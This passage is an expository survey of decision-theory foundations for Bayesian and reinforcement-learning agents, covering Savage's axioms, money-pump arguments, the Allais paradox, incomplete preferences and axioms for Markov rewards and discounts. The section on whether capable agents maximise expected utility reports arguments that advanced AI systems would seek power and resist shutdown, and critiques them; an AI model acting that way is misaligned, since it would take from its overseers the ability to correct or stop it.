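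These cones can share only their boundaries. If some x lay inside both, −x would too, and so would the origin, which is halfway between x and −x. A small ball around the origin would then be acceptable, and scaling it up would make every contract acceptable, including guaranteed losses. Convex regions whose interiors don't meet can be separated by a flat surface. Here the surface passes through the origin, so the acceptable contracts fill one side of it. With two events the surface is a line, which in the example is x₁ + 3x₂ = 0. Dividing its coefficients by their sum gives the probabilities 1/4 and 3/4. Condition 4 ensures that no coefficient is negative.

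Condition 3 is a strong assumption. It requires an agent that accepts a contract to also accept it at a million times the stakes, which is reasonable if the numbers are utilities but not if they are money. Conditions 1 and 2 are also strong, because they rule out an agent that cautiously declines both (3, −1) and (−3, 1). A later section discusses whether such caution is reasonable when the probabilities are unknown.

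Sunehag and Hutter say that an agent prefers x to y when x − y is acceptable. If the event depends on the action, they imagine a contract that pays xᵢ − yⱼ, where i is observed in the environment resulting from one action and j in the environment resulting from the other. The theorem then gives a separate set of probabilities for each action, and the agent picks the action with the higher expected reward. The contract is hypothetical because an agent that takes one action never observes the result of the other.

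Choosing a sequence of actions reduces to choosing one policy at the start. For any finite number of steps, the agent's preferences after a given history match the expected total reward under some probabilities for future observations, given that history and the actions still to come. The unknown event can also be the environment itself. Each policy is then a contract that lists its expected return in every candidate environment, and the agent maximises a weighted sum of those returns, which is the Bayesian objective J(π, ξ) from the first section.

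The probabilities are implicit, since Sunehag and Hutter allow the decision maker to be a person, a dog or a set of rules that contains no explicit probabilities. The theorem also requires the agent to respond coherently to every possible contract, or every possible reward scheme. An agent with only one task may not need numerical probabilities. For example, to choose between two equally good and equally expensive pizza companies, it only needs to believe that one is on time more often.

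### Why update by Bayes's rule?

Savage defines a preference given an event B by changing two acts so that they have the same consequences outside B, and then asking which the person prefers. Postulate P2 guarantees that the answer doesn't depend on which shared consequences are chosen. When the two acts' expected utilities are compared, the terms for states outside B cancel. Dividing what remains by P(B) leaves the order unchanged and turns each P(s) into P(s)/P(B), the conditional probability given by Bayes's rule.

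Sunehag and Hutter use contracts that pay nothing unless B happens. For example, the slot machine from the first section is equally likely to be good or bad, and its chance of paying out is 3/4 if it is good and 1/4 if it is bad. A contract pays 1 if the machine is good and −2 if it is bad, but is void unless the first play pays out. The probability of a good machine and a payout is 0.375, and that of a bad machine and a payout is 0.125. The expected reward is 0.375 × 1 − 0.125 × 2 = 0.125, so the agent accepts. Dividing this by the 0.5 probability of a payout gives 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25, which is what an agent with a posterior of 0.75 for a good machine would calculate.

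The agent holds all these preferences before it plays. It could satisfy P1 to P7 both now and after the payout, even if its probabilities at the two times were unrelated. The missing assumption is dynamic consistency, which requires the agent's later preferences to respect the choices it planned for each contingency. Hanany and Klibanoff call dynamic consistency the primary justification for Bayesian updating.

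An agent that lacks dynamic consistency can do worse by its own standards. With two plays, the best plan was to try the new machine, stay if it paid and otherwise switch to the old one, which gave an expected return of 1.0625. Suppose the agent makes this plan but then takes a payout as evidence that the machine is bad, and a loss as evidence that it is good. It will switch after a payout and stay after a loss, which lowers its expected return to 0.9375.

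Theorists often add a further condition, consequentialism, under which preferences after an observation do not depend on past actions, missed payoffs or events that did not happen. Galanis notes that the two conditions together form the basis of backward induction and dynamic programming, which solve a problem from its last step to its first. *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (Ghirardato, 2002) derives expected utility and Bayesian updating together from axioms about conditional preferences.

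Binmore accepts that the argument holds for an agent that has examined every possible observation in advance. Any other agent might see something surprising, think harder, and sensibly abandon its earlier plan. This is a serious objection to Bayes's rule as a norm for people and for machines with limited computing power, but it does not affect the definition of a Bayes-optimal policy. That policy maximises expected return under the prior from the outset, so following the initial plan is part of the definition, and the posterior is used to work out what the plan requires.

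### Many priors, and many readings of the same choices

The postulates do not determine which prior an agent should have. A dispatcher who gives a strike a probability of 0.25 and one who gives it 0.9 can both satisfy all of them, and *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited* calls the compatible assignments "quite arbitrary". Savage did not expect reasoning to bring people into complete agreement. The theorem also derives probabilities from preferences, which is the reverse of how most decisions are made. Gaifman and Liu observe that the cook in the omelette example forms a preference from how likely the egg is to be rotten and how tiresome it is to wash a saucer. The designer of a Bayesian agent likewise has to supply the prior, and a later section discusses proposals for a universal one.

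Even a complete record of someone's preferences determines their probabilities only if utility does not depend on the state. Suppose one dispatcher thinks a strike has a probability of 1/4 and values each outcome the same whether or not there is a strike. Another thinks the probability is 1/2, but gives every outcome half as much utility as the first dispatcher does during a strike and one and a half times as much otherwise. The second dispatcher's choices then weight outcomes by 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 in a strike and 1/2 × 3/2 = 3/4 otherwise, which are the first dispatcher's weights, so both make the same choices. P3 and P4 do not distinguish them, because both rank the outcomes in the same order in every state and prefer the same bets.

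Savage's probabilities are therefore unique only if we assume that a consequence has the same utility in every state. According to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016), Jacques Drèze set out this problem in full in 1961, and Aumann did so later in letters to Savage. In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, Karni and Schmeidler drop the assumption and instead use how a person's preferences change with new information about the states.

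Sunehag and Hutter's environments show the same ambiguity. Suppose the best achievable return is 10 in one environment and 1 in another. One agent gives them equal probability and maximises expected return. Another gives them probabilities of 10/11 and 1/11 and maximises the expected fraction of the best achievable return. Both agents initially make the same choices. In practice, reinforcement learning removes the ambiguity in the calculation by stipulating that a reward of 1 counts as 1 in every environment, but this doesn't show that the designer has put the rewards of different environments on the right scale.

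### Small worlds

Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to plan one's whole life as a single choice among acts, and said that people could not plan even a picnic or a game of chess this way. He therefore confined the theory to small worlds, which are simplified descriptions that leave out most distinctions between states. He admitted that he had no general criteria for choosing them. The ideal person in his theory also knows every mathematical fact that logic can decide, and so could never be uncertain about the best move in chess.

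Binmore argues that a small world is one in which a person can compare all their possible future judgements and revise them until they are consistent. Savage revised his own choices in this way when the economist Maurice Allais showed him that some of them violated his theory. Binmore objects to later Bayesians who apply the theory everywhere, but he counts any game as a small world almost by definition. By the same reasoning, a simulated task with a specified set of environments would be a small world, but a robot's work in a city probably would not.

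Savage's P3 also fails if a consequence is just "owning a bathing suit", because a suit is worth more than a tennis racket at the seaside and less elsewhere. Savage's remedy is to describe consequences more fully, for example as "a refreshing swim with friends". But his proof needs, for each consequence, a constant act that produces it in every state. Some of these acts are impossible, such as one that provides a swim where there is no water. Gaifman and Liu give the example of a good six-egg omelette made from five good eggs and a rotten one. They prove that two constant acts are enough, provided that the person prefers one to the other and every act has finitely many consequences, so the theory no longer needs most of the impossible acts.

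### Infinitely many environments

Savage's measure is only guaranteed to be finitely additive. The probabilities of finitely many mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens, but this need not hold for infinitely many. Such a measure could assign probability 0 to each of infinitely many environments and probability 1 to the whole set. The sum Σ ξ(μ) J(π, μ) would then be 0 for every policy, so the Bayesian objective would not rank any policy above another.

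Countable additivity, which rules this out, needs a further assumption. In Abdellaoui and Wakker's version, if a sequence of events keeps shrinking and no state belongs to all of them, a bet on these events must eventually become worse than any given act that is better than the losing prize. Sunehag and Hutter show that countable additivity follows from their conditions if the payoffs of every contract the agent must judge tend to 0 along the list of environments, but not if the agent must judge all bounded contracts.

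Sunehag and Hutter's counterexample is an agent that judges a contract by the long-run average of its payoffs across the list of environments. It would accept a contract that loses 1,000 in each of the first million environments and gains 1 in every later one, because no finite number of environments affects the average. To exclude such agents, they require that each contract have some point in the list such that setting all payoffs after that point, or after any later point, to 0 leaves the agent's decision unchanged.

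## Is it a mistake to violate the axioms?

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage do not show that it is a mistake to violate their axioms. The usual argument against violating them is that an agent who does so may make a series of choices that each seem good at the time, and end up with less than it could have had.

### Trading in a circle

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes an academic in 1955 who has been offered a full professorship at $5,000. The dean could also offer an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers the full post to the associate post, and the associate post to the assistant post, because the extra prestige is worth $500. But they prefer the assistant post to the full post, because $1,000 is too much to give up. These preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity.

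The dean offers to replace the full professorship with the assistant post for a $20 bribe, and the academic pays. The dean then offers the associate post for another $20 and the full professorship for a third $20, and the academic accepts both offers. The academic now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the offers. Philosophers call someone in this position a money pump.

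An academic who knew that exactly three offers were coming would avoid the trap. They would accept the third offer if they got that far, so accepting the second would lead to the full professorship at a total cost of $60. They would rather refuse the second and have the assistant post at a total cost of $20. They would therefore accept only the first offer, paying $20 for a post they like better than the original one.

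Gustafsson's improved version also works against people who reason backwards in this way. The academic again starts with the full professorship, and the dean makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as the academic accepts one:

1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. Swap it for the associate post, free of charge.
3. Swap it for the assistant post, free of charge.

At the third offer, the academic would take the assistant post. The second offer is therefore effectively a choice between the associate post and the assistant post, and they would take the associate post. That makes the first offer a choice between the associate post and the full professorship less $20. The academic prefers the full professorship less $20, so they pay, although they could have kept the professorship for nothing by refusing all three offers.

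This argument assumes that the academic knows the whole sequence of offers, trusts themselves to choose rationally later on, and considers only the options that are still open. It doesn't assume that anyone is likely to meet such a dean. Gustafsson holds that preferences are irrational if there is any possible situation in which they would force someone to pay for what they could keep for free, because rationality should not depend on luck. This may be enough to support a claim about how agents ought to choose, but predicting that agents with cyclic preferences will lose money also requires evidence about the situations they will meet.

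One objection is that even sensible preferences can lead to a loss if the offers never end. Suppose someone who likes money receives an endless series of offers, each adding a dollar, but must return the money and pay a penalty if they accept them all. Each offer looks worth accepting. Gustafsson replies that foresight prevents the loss, since a person who expected to accept every later offer would do better to refuse the first. He only sketches an answer to the harder question of when the person should stop accepting.

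### Allais's choices

The best-known challenge to independence comes from Maurice Allais, who asked people to choose between L1 and L2, and then between L3 and L4.

| | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| L4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer L1 to L2, because they don't want to risk a guaranteed million. They also prefer L4 to L3, because they will probably get nothing either way and the prize in L4 is much bigger.

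No utility function fits both preferences. Writing u(1) for the utility of a million dollars, the preference for L1 requires

u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0), and so 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

The preference for L4 requires

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0), and so 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1).

These two conclusions contradict each other whatever the shape of u. The falling value of extra money, which explained why a poor man might refuse Bernoulli's ticket, therefore can't explain Allais's pattern. The conflict comes from the last column of the table, which is the only difference between the two choices. Within each choice, both lotteries have the same result in that column.

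A review of the philosopher Lara Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* distinguishes three responses to preferences that violate the axioms. One can reject expected utility theory, call the preferences irrational, or describe the outcomes differently.

Savage at first shared the common preferences but later decided that they were a mistake. The economist Peter Hammond quotes his explanation in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022). A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he realises that if he already owned the car, he would not spend $93.85 on a radio. Savage thought the large sum common to both options had distorted the man's judgement of the small difference between them.

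Describing the outcomes differently can make the preferences consistent. Someone who gets nothing from L2 gave up a guaranteed million and may bitterly regret it, while someone who gets nothing from L4 has little to regret. Suppose getting nothing has a utility of 0, getting nothing with regret −2, getting one million 1 and getting five million 1.2. Expected utility theory then recommends both L1 and L4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that any preferences could be made consistent in this way, so the theory would rule nothing out. Gustafsson therefore counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. Regret also can't explain the choices of someone who is choosing for a charity and will never learn the result.

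### Planning one thing and doing another

The case for independence is stronger when the choice has two stages. Suppose that in the first stage there is an 89 per cent chance that the agent gets nothing and the game ends. Otherwise the agent chooses between a million dollars for certain and a gamble that pays five million with probability 10/11. Planning to take the million amounts to L3, since it gives an 11 per cent chance of a million. Planning to gamble amounts to L4, since it gives a 10 per cent chance of five million (0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10).

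An agent with the common preferences plans to gamble. If the draw goes well, however, the agent can choose a certain million, and the caution that led it to choose L1 may lead it to take the money. It then abandons the plan it considered best, although it has learned nothing that it hadn't allowed for.

This can cost the agent money. Suppose it already holds L4, and a dealer announces that if the draw goes well, they will offer to swap the gamble for a certain million. The agent foresees that it would accept, which would turn L4 into L3. It prefers L4, so it would rather pay the dealer $10 now not to make the offer. It then has L4 minus $10, when it could have kept both L4 and the $10 by not paying and later refusing the swap.

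Some agents with Allais's preferences would still want to gamble after a good draw, so this dealer could not exploit them. But these agents would change their minds with the first pair of lotteries. When the 89 per cent branch pays a million instead of nothing, they plan to take the certain million in the other branch, which amounts to choosing L1, but they gamble if they reach that branch.

Gustafsson has a version that works against both kinds of agent. A coin toss determines whether the agent receives L2 or L3. After the toss, the agent can pay $10 to swap L2 for L1, or L3 for L4, and with Allais's preferences it would pay in either case. Before the toss, however, its chances are the same with or without the swaps, at 50 per cent for one million, 5 per cent for five million and 45 per cent for nothing. An agent that foresees this would pay $5 in advance not to be offered the swaps, although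 it could refuse them for free.

Hammond turned this kind of reasoning into a general theorem in 1988. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, presents a summary of the theorem's premises that an AI model wrote and Hammond praised. One premise is that only achievable consequences matter, so two decision trees that offer the same consequences must lead to the same results, whatever their shape. Another is that an agent's choice at any point doesn't depend on how it got there. The theorem also requires the agent to have a rule for every finite decision tree.

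In the two-stage game, the second premise requires the agent to choose after the draw exactly as it would without the draw. The first premise requires it to choose the same way when it picks between L3 and L4 in a single step. The argument works for any prize in the 89 per cent branch, so that prize can never affect the choice, as independence requires. If small changes in the odds also never make an acceptable choice suddenly unacceptable, the agent must maximise expected utility.

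Violating continuity does not expose an agent to quite this kind of money pump. The dispatcher who would accept no added chance of losing a donor organ would pay the same $10 to remove a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-trillion risk of loss. Gustafsson considers this arbitrarily close to pure exploitation, but accepts that it may be less clearly irrational than paying for nothing, because the dispatcher gets a slightly safer delivery.

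### Sticking to the plan

An agent could avoid these losses by carrying out its original plan. In the two-stage game, it would gamble after a good draw because it had planned to, even if it would have taken the million had the game started with that choice. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this approach, called resolute choice, which rejects Hammond's premise that the route to a choice point is irrelevant. His *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) argues that the conditions behind the usual theory are each plausible but may conflict, and that weakening them to avoid the conflict removes the theory's usual foundations.

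Gustafsson asks what happens when an agent adopts a plan. If it still prefers the certain million after the draw, following the plan means gambling against its own preference. If adopting the plan makes it prefer the gamble, it avoids the problem only by giving up the preferences that caused it. If the plan makes it unable to take the million, it could bind itself at the start, an option the original problem did not include. Finally, the agent might value keeping to its plans. Gustafsson replies that the reasons for the plan no longer apply after the draw, so it would be irrational to care about the plan for its own sake.

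These objections have less practical force for a program. Its designer can compare whole policies in advance and install the one with the best overall distribution of results, which the program then carries out. Gustafsson could fairly reply that installing a policy is the extra option of binding oneself. But if programs commonly have that option, the threat of exploitation gives their designers little reason to insist on independence.

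### Giving risk its own weight

Buchak rejects independence and offers another way to evaluate lotteries, called risk-weighted expected utility. Arrange the outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁ to uₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting outcome i or something better. The value of the lottery is then

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The agent is sure of at least u₁, and each further term is a possible improvement. The risk function r, which rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, determines how much the chance of an improvement counts. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility (*Buchak on risk and rationality*, 2014). A function such as r(p) = √p makes the agent seek risks, and r(p) = p² makes it avoid them. An outcome's weight depends on both its own probability and the probability of doing strictly better. *Generalizations of risk-weighted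 expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) starts from this feature.

Problems like Allais's motivated the theory, as Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, observe. The example that Thoma and Weisberg discuss gives nothing a utility of 0, one million 1 and five million 2. With r(p) = p², the four lotteries have these values:

| Lottery | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 1 |
| L2 | 0.99² + 0.10² | 0.9901 |
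| L3 | 0.11² | 0.0121 |
| L4 | 0.10² + 0.10² | 0.02 |

The agent prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, as many people do. Reducing the chance of winning something from 100 to 99 per cent lowers r by about 0.02, while reducing it from 11 to 10 per cent lowers r by about 0.002. The agent is therefore willing to give up much more to make a good result certain than to make an unlikely one slightly more likely.

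The theory does not stop the agent from changing its plans. After the draw, this agent values the gamble at 2 × (10/11)², or about 1.65, and the certain million at 1, so it would gamble. It planned to do so in the second pair of lotteries but not in the first. It must either be resolute and stick to its original plan, or sometimes pay to remove the option to gamble.

Thoma and Weisberg object instead that a million dollars is a final outcome only in what Savage called a small world. In a fuller description, the money's value to someone depends on their health, their job and much else, so even L1 is a gamble. They find that under one natural way of describing the choices in full, Buchak's model becomes risk-seeking rather than risk-averse, which puts its explanation of Allais's pattern in doubt. Buchak's *Replies to Commentators* (2017) answers them and also discusses whether the theory exposes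 an agent to Dutch books.

### Options that the agent cannot rank

*On The Independence Axiom* describes the other three axioms as relatively uncontroversial, but people have doubted completeness, starting with von Neumann and Morgenstern. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) point out that incomplete preferences are everywhere in ordinary life, and that orthodox decision theory has no advice for people who have them.

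Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) gives the example of someone who must choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. But they may still have no preference after the dollar is added. In that case, they have what philosophers call a preferential gap between the egg and the album. They can still choose, perhaps by tossing a coin, without being indifferent.

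An agent with such gaps seems open to exploitation. Suppose the agent owns the egg, and a dealer offers the album in exchange. If the agent accepts, the dealer offers to return the egg for the album and a dollar. The agent has no preference between trading and not trading in either case, so it may accept both offers. It would then have the egg but be a dollar poorer than if it had refused both.

Thornley replies that the agent's preferences don't require it to accept both trades. It can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After trading the egg for the album, it will refuse to trade the album for the egg minus a dollar.

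This policy never requires the agent to choose against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers. Suppose it gives up A for a choice between B and C, and the policy rules out B because B is worse than A. The policy would conflict with its preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then C would also be worse than A, and an agent with foresight would not have given up A.

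Gustafsson, writing a year before Thornley, had a more elaborate trap for such agents. He argues that a cautious agent would refuse the first trade above, because accepting it might lead to the egg less a dollar and could not lead to anything the agent prefers to the egg. He then uses this caution against the agent. The agent owns the egg, and the dealer makes up to four offers, stopping if the agent accepts one:

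1. Keep the egg and pay $1.
2. Keep the egg and pay $2.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

The agent has no preference between the egg and the album less a dollar, so it might accept the fourth offer. That would be worse than accepting the third, so a cautious agent would accept the third. At the second offer, the agent is then choosing between the egg less $2 and the album, and might take either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks a loss of $2, and the agent doesn't expect to get anything it prefers to the egg less $1 by refusing. The cautious agent pays the dollar, although it could have kept the egg for free by refusing every offer.

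Thornley's policy avoids this trap too. An agent that has refused the album will not accept the album less a dollar, so it can safely refuse all four offers. Gustafsson objects that policies of this kind make the agent's choice depend on options it no longer has. By the fourth offer, the album is no longer available for free, and he sees nothing irrational in accepting the album less a dollar. But he grants that the agent can follow such a policy without choosing against its preferences, unlike a resolute agent that gambles while preferring the certain million.

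Gustafsson's objection shows at most that the agent is free to break its policy. An agent that reliably follows its policy loses nothing, so the objection matters more to theories of what rationality requires than to predictions of what capable agents will be like.

Hammond's theorem gives another argument for completeness, but completeness follows almost by definition. Hammond requires a decision rule to always give at least one acceptable option, and if both options in a pair are acceptable, he counts them as equally good. In a comment on Grilo's post, Anthony DiGiovanni objects that this describes an agent's behaviour without showing that the agent should have complete preferences when it deliberates.

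Even the description can fail, as in the case of the egg and the album. If the egg tied with the album, and the album tied with the egg less a dollar, then by transitivity the egg would tie with the egg less a dollar, but the agent prefers the egg. Thornley's agent instead violates Hammond's premise about choice points, because it might pick the egg less a dollar over the album in a fresh choice, but not after giving up the egg. The disputes over independence and completeness therefore depend heavily on whether an agent may let its past affect its choices.

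### Will capable agents maximise expected utility?

Researchers in AI safety have often used money pumps to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. As Thornley reconstructs their argument, certain "coherence theorems" show that an agent that does not act as an expected utility maximiser is liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another by its own standards. The researchers claim that sufficiently advanced agents will not choose such strategies, and conclude that these agents will act as expected utility maximisers. Many writers add that such agents would probably seek power and resist attempts to shut them down. Thornley traces the claim about theorems to a 2007 paper by Stephen Omohundro.

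Thornley denies that any such theorem exists. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage are not about bad strategies. Dutch book arguments involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The closest candidate is the complete class theorem. According to this theorem, a policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probability to every circumstance if and only if no other policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none. But the theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

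Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms also depend on completeness. This is true of the arguments for the full axioms, but the money pumps against cyclic preferences and against Allais's choices work without completeness, so incomplete preferences do not protect an agent from every money pump.

A critic in the comments on Thornley's post replied that all theorems have assumptions, and proved a small coherence theorem: if an agent has a price for switching between any two situations, and no series of switches can drain its money, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. The critic agreed that putting a price on every switch assumes completeness, and that theorems of this kind cannot by themselves establish that AI is dangerous, since one must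 also argue that AI systems will have goals. The critic thought there were plausible arguments of a different sort for that.

An agent with cyclic preferences may repeatedly pay for trades that return it to where it started. If it often meets people or situations that exploit this, it will do worse than an agent that doesn't make such trades, and training or competition could then remove the cycles from its preferences. The same pressure gives no clear reason to expect complete preferences, because an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid losses by remembering what it has turned down. Reinforcement learning might still produce complete preferences, because the expected return is a number that ranks any two policies, and training rewards an agent for following that ranking. Whether the trained agent adopts the ranking as its own is an empirical question, which a later section discusses.

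## When can preferences be written as a sum of rewards?

The axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern give one utility to each outcome. For a reinforcement learning agent, the outcome is a whole history, but the agent receives a reward at every step, and its return is the discounted sum of these rewards. In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which states that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a number that the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) points out that if Sutton is right, and if John McCarthy was right to define intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

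If a designer's preferences between lotteries over histories satisfy the four axioms, each history h has a utility u(h), and we can set the utility of the empty history to 0. The designer can always define the reward for a step t as the utility it adds, u(h·t) − u(h), where h·t is h followed by t. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so in this weak sense every such goal is a sum of rewards. But each reward may depend on everything that happened earlier, so calculating it may require a complete memory. The hypothesis is more useful, and harder to satisfy, if the reward must be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the latest step.

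Suppose a van reaches a depot by the coast road or the motorway, and then continues by a bridge or a tunnel. The designer has these utilities:

| | Then the bridge | Then the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Coast road | 3 | 2 |
| Motorway | 1 | 2 |

The four axioms allow these preferences. But the bridge is better than the tunnel after the coast road and worse after the motorway, so no fixed rewards for the bridge and the tunnel fit both cases. The best choice at the depot depends on how the van got there, even though the roads ahead are the same either way. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use a similar example to show that a Markov reward needs a further axiom.

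### Discounts that depend on the state

In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) made an earlier attempt to find the missing axioms and arrived at a more general formula than the usual discounted sum. Pitis applies the four axioms to pairs of a starting state and a policy, and assumes that preferences between these pairs do not depend on the time or on what happened before. Pitis then adds three axioms. The first is that the agent is indifferent between policies that behave identically from the given state. The second, a form of dynamic consistency, is that the agent ranks its plans for the future the same way just before and just after an action. The third is that what a policy does after the first n steps matters less and less as n grows.

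Dynamic consistency does most of the work. Before taking action a in state s, the agent ranks its later plans Π by U(s, aΠ), the utility of taking a and then following Π. After the action, it ranks them by the expected utility of following Π from the next state s′. If the two rankings agree, the two utilities represent the same preferences. As an earlier section showed, one must then be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant:

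U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)]

This is the Bellman equation, with the constant R as the reward and the multiplier Γ as the discount, except that the discount can vary with the state and action.

Pitis shows with an example that a fixed discount is sometimes not enough to represent preferences. Someone walks forever along a cliff that has three parallel paths. They can step down from the high path to the middle one, and from there to the low one, but cannot climb back up.

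| Walk | Utility |
|---|---|
| Low path for ever | 100 |
| Start on the middle path and step down at once | 80 |
| Start on the middle path, stay for one step, then step down | 70 |
| Start on the high path and step down twice at once | 70 |
| Start on the high path, stay for one step, then step down twice | 60 |
| High path for ever | 50 |
| Middle path for ever | 0 |

Suppose γ is 0.9. An extra step on the middle path lowers the utility from 80 to 70, so its reward must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. An extra step on the high path lowers the utility from 70 to 60, so its reward must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. Staying forever is then worth −20 on the middle path and −30 on the high path, which is the wrong order. Any other fixed γ below 1 also puts the middle path 10 ahead. The utilities fit Pitis's equation if the discount differs between the paths. For example, staying on the middle path can have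 a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875, and staying on the high path a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5.

The discount can even exceed 1 in some states, as long as the distant future contributes almost nothing to expected utility. Suppose a walker who tries to stay on the high path slips to the middle path half the time, and then steps down at once for a utility of 80. With a reward of 25 and a discount of 1.2, the utility of this policy satisfies U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80), which gives 182.5. The discounted rewards would grow without limit if the walker never slipped, but that has probability 0.

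A designer who only cares about the best policy can still use a fixed discount. For any γ below 1, Pitis constructs rewards that give the best policy its correct utility in every state and keep it optimal. The rewards of −2 and −3 above are an example, and under them the best policy is correctly to step down at once. But such rewards can rank other policies wrongly. Starting on the high path, a walker who steps down once and then stays on the middle path gets a true utility of −2, compared with 50 for staying high. Under the constructed rewards, the values are −20 and −30, so the worse policy looks better. This matters because an agent in a complex environment may never find the best policy, and its training then depends on how the rewards rank the others.

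### Forgetting the past

Most of the choices in Pitis's theory never arise in practice, because an agent in one state never chooses between policies that start in different states. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh instead rank lotteries over finite histories, and replace the extra axioms with one they call memorylessness. It requires that putting the same history in front of two lotteries never changes which is better. The preferences in the van example violate this axiom, because whether the bridge is better than the tunnel depends on whether the van took the coast road or the motorway.

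Memorylessness leads to a reward by the same reasoning as before. The preferences between lotteries are the same with and without the step t in front, so the two utilities differ only by a positive multiple and a constant:

u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t) u(h)

The designer therefore needs only two numbers for each kind of step, instead of one number for every history. Memorylessness does not guarantee that the multiplier m(t) is 1, as a simple sum of rewards would require. Suppose the coast road has a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 0.1, and the motorway has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 1. The bridge is worth 10 and the tunnel 5. The coast road is better than the motorway on its own, and the bridge is better than the tunnel, but the coast road followed by the bridge has a utility of 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3, while the motorway followed by the tunnel has 1 + 1 × 5 = 6.

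A stronger axiom, additivity, rules this out. Suppose two lotteries each have a branch that starts with the same history and has the same probability in both. Under additivity, replacing that history with another in this branch of both lotteries doesn't change which lottery is better. The multiplier must then be 1. A fair coin toss that gives h on heads and the empty history on tails is as good as one with the outcomes swapped. If we put t at the start of the heads branch in both, they are still equally good by additivity, so an even chance of t·h or the empty history is as good as an even chance of t or h. In utilities, r(t) + m(t)u(h) = r(t) + u(h), so m(t) = 1 unless u(h) is 0.

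Additivity lets a designer judge each part of a history separately. This works if the goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible, but not if the second parcel is worthless without the first. Under a still stronger axiom, only the first and last states count, as in chess or freestyle swimming but not in figure skating. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that the utility of a history is then φ(last state) − φ(first state) for some function φ, which they call a potential.

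### One axiom for rewards and discounts

Bowling and colleagues cover the discounted and undiscounted cases with a single axiom. They also drop the assumption that the environment is an MDP. In their theory, preferences concern histories of observation-action pairs, whatever environment produces them.

Their idea is that the difference between two futures A and B shrinks by a factor γ(t) when the step t comes before both:

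u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

This equation is about utilities, but an axiom has to be about preferences. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives

u(t·A) + γ(t) u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t) u(A).

Dividing by 1 + γ(t) makes the weights on each side add up to 1, so that each side is the expected utility of a lottery. The equation then holds if the agent is indifferent between these lotteries:

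1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A

Bowling and colleagues call this axiom temporal γ-indifference. If γ(t) is 1, each lottery is a coin toss between the two futures, and the agent does not care which of them t delays, even if it much prefers A to B. If γ(t) is less than 1, delaying the better future reduces value more than delaying the worse one, so the delayed and immediate futures have different probabilities to compensate.

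The Markov reward theorem states that preferences satisfy the four axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if some utility represents them in expectation and obeys the recursion

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h), with a utility of 0 for the empty history.

The proof from the axioms takes one line. If B is the empty history, then u(B) = 0 and u(t·B) = u(t), so the equation above becomes u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A), where u(t) is the reward r(t). Applying this recursion to a three-step history gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃), which is the usual return if the discount is the same for every step. A discount of 0 ends an episode, since nothing after that step counts. Bowling and colleagues have formalised the theorem in Lean 4, the proof-checking language from an earlier section.

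Temporal γ-indifference is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any positive number, and to additivity if γ(t) is always 1. Bowling and colleagues normally restrict γ(t) to between 0 and 1, which excludes Pitis's discount of 1.2.

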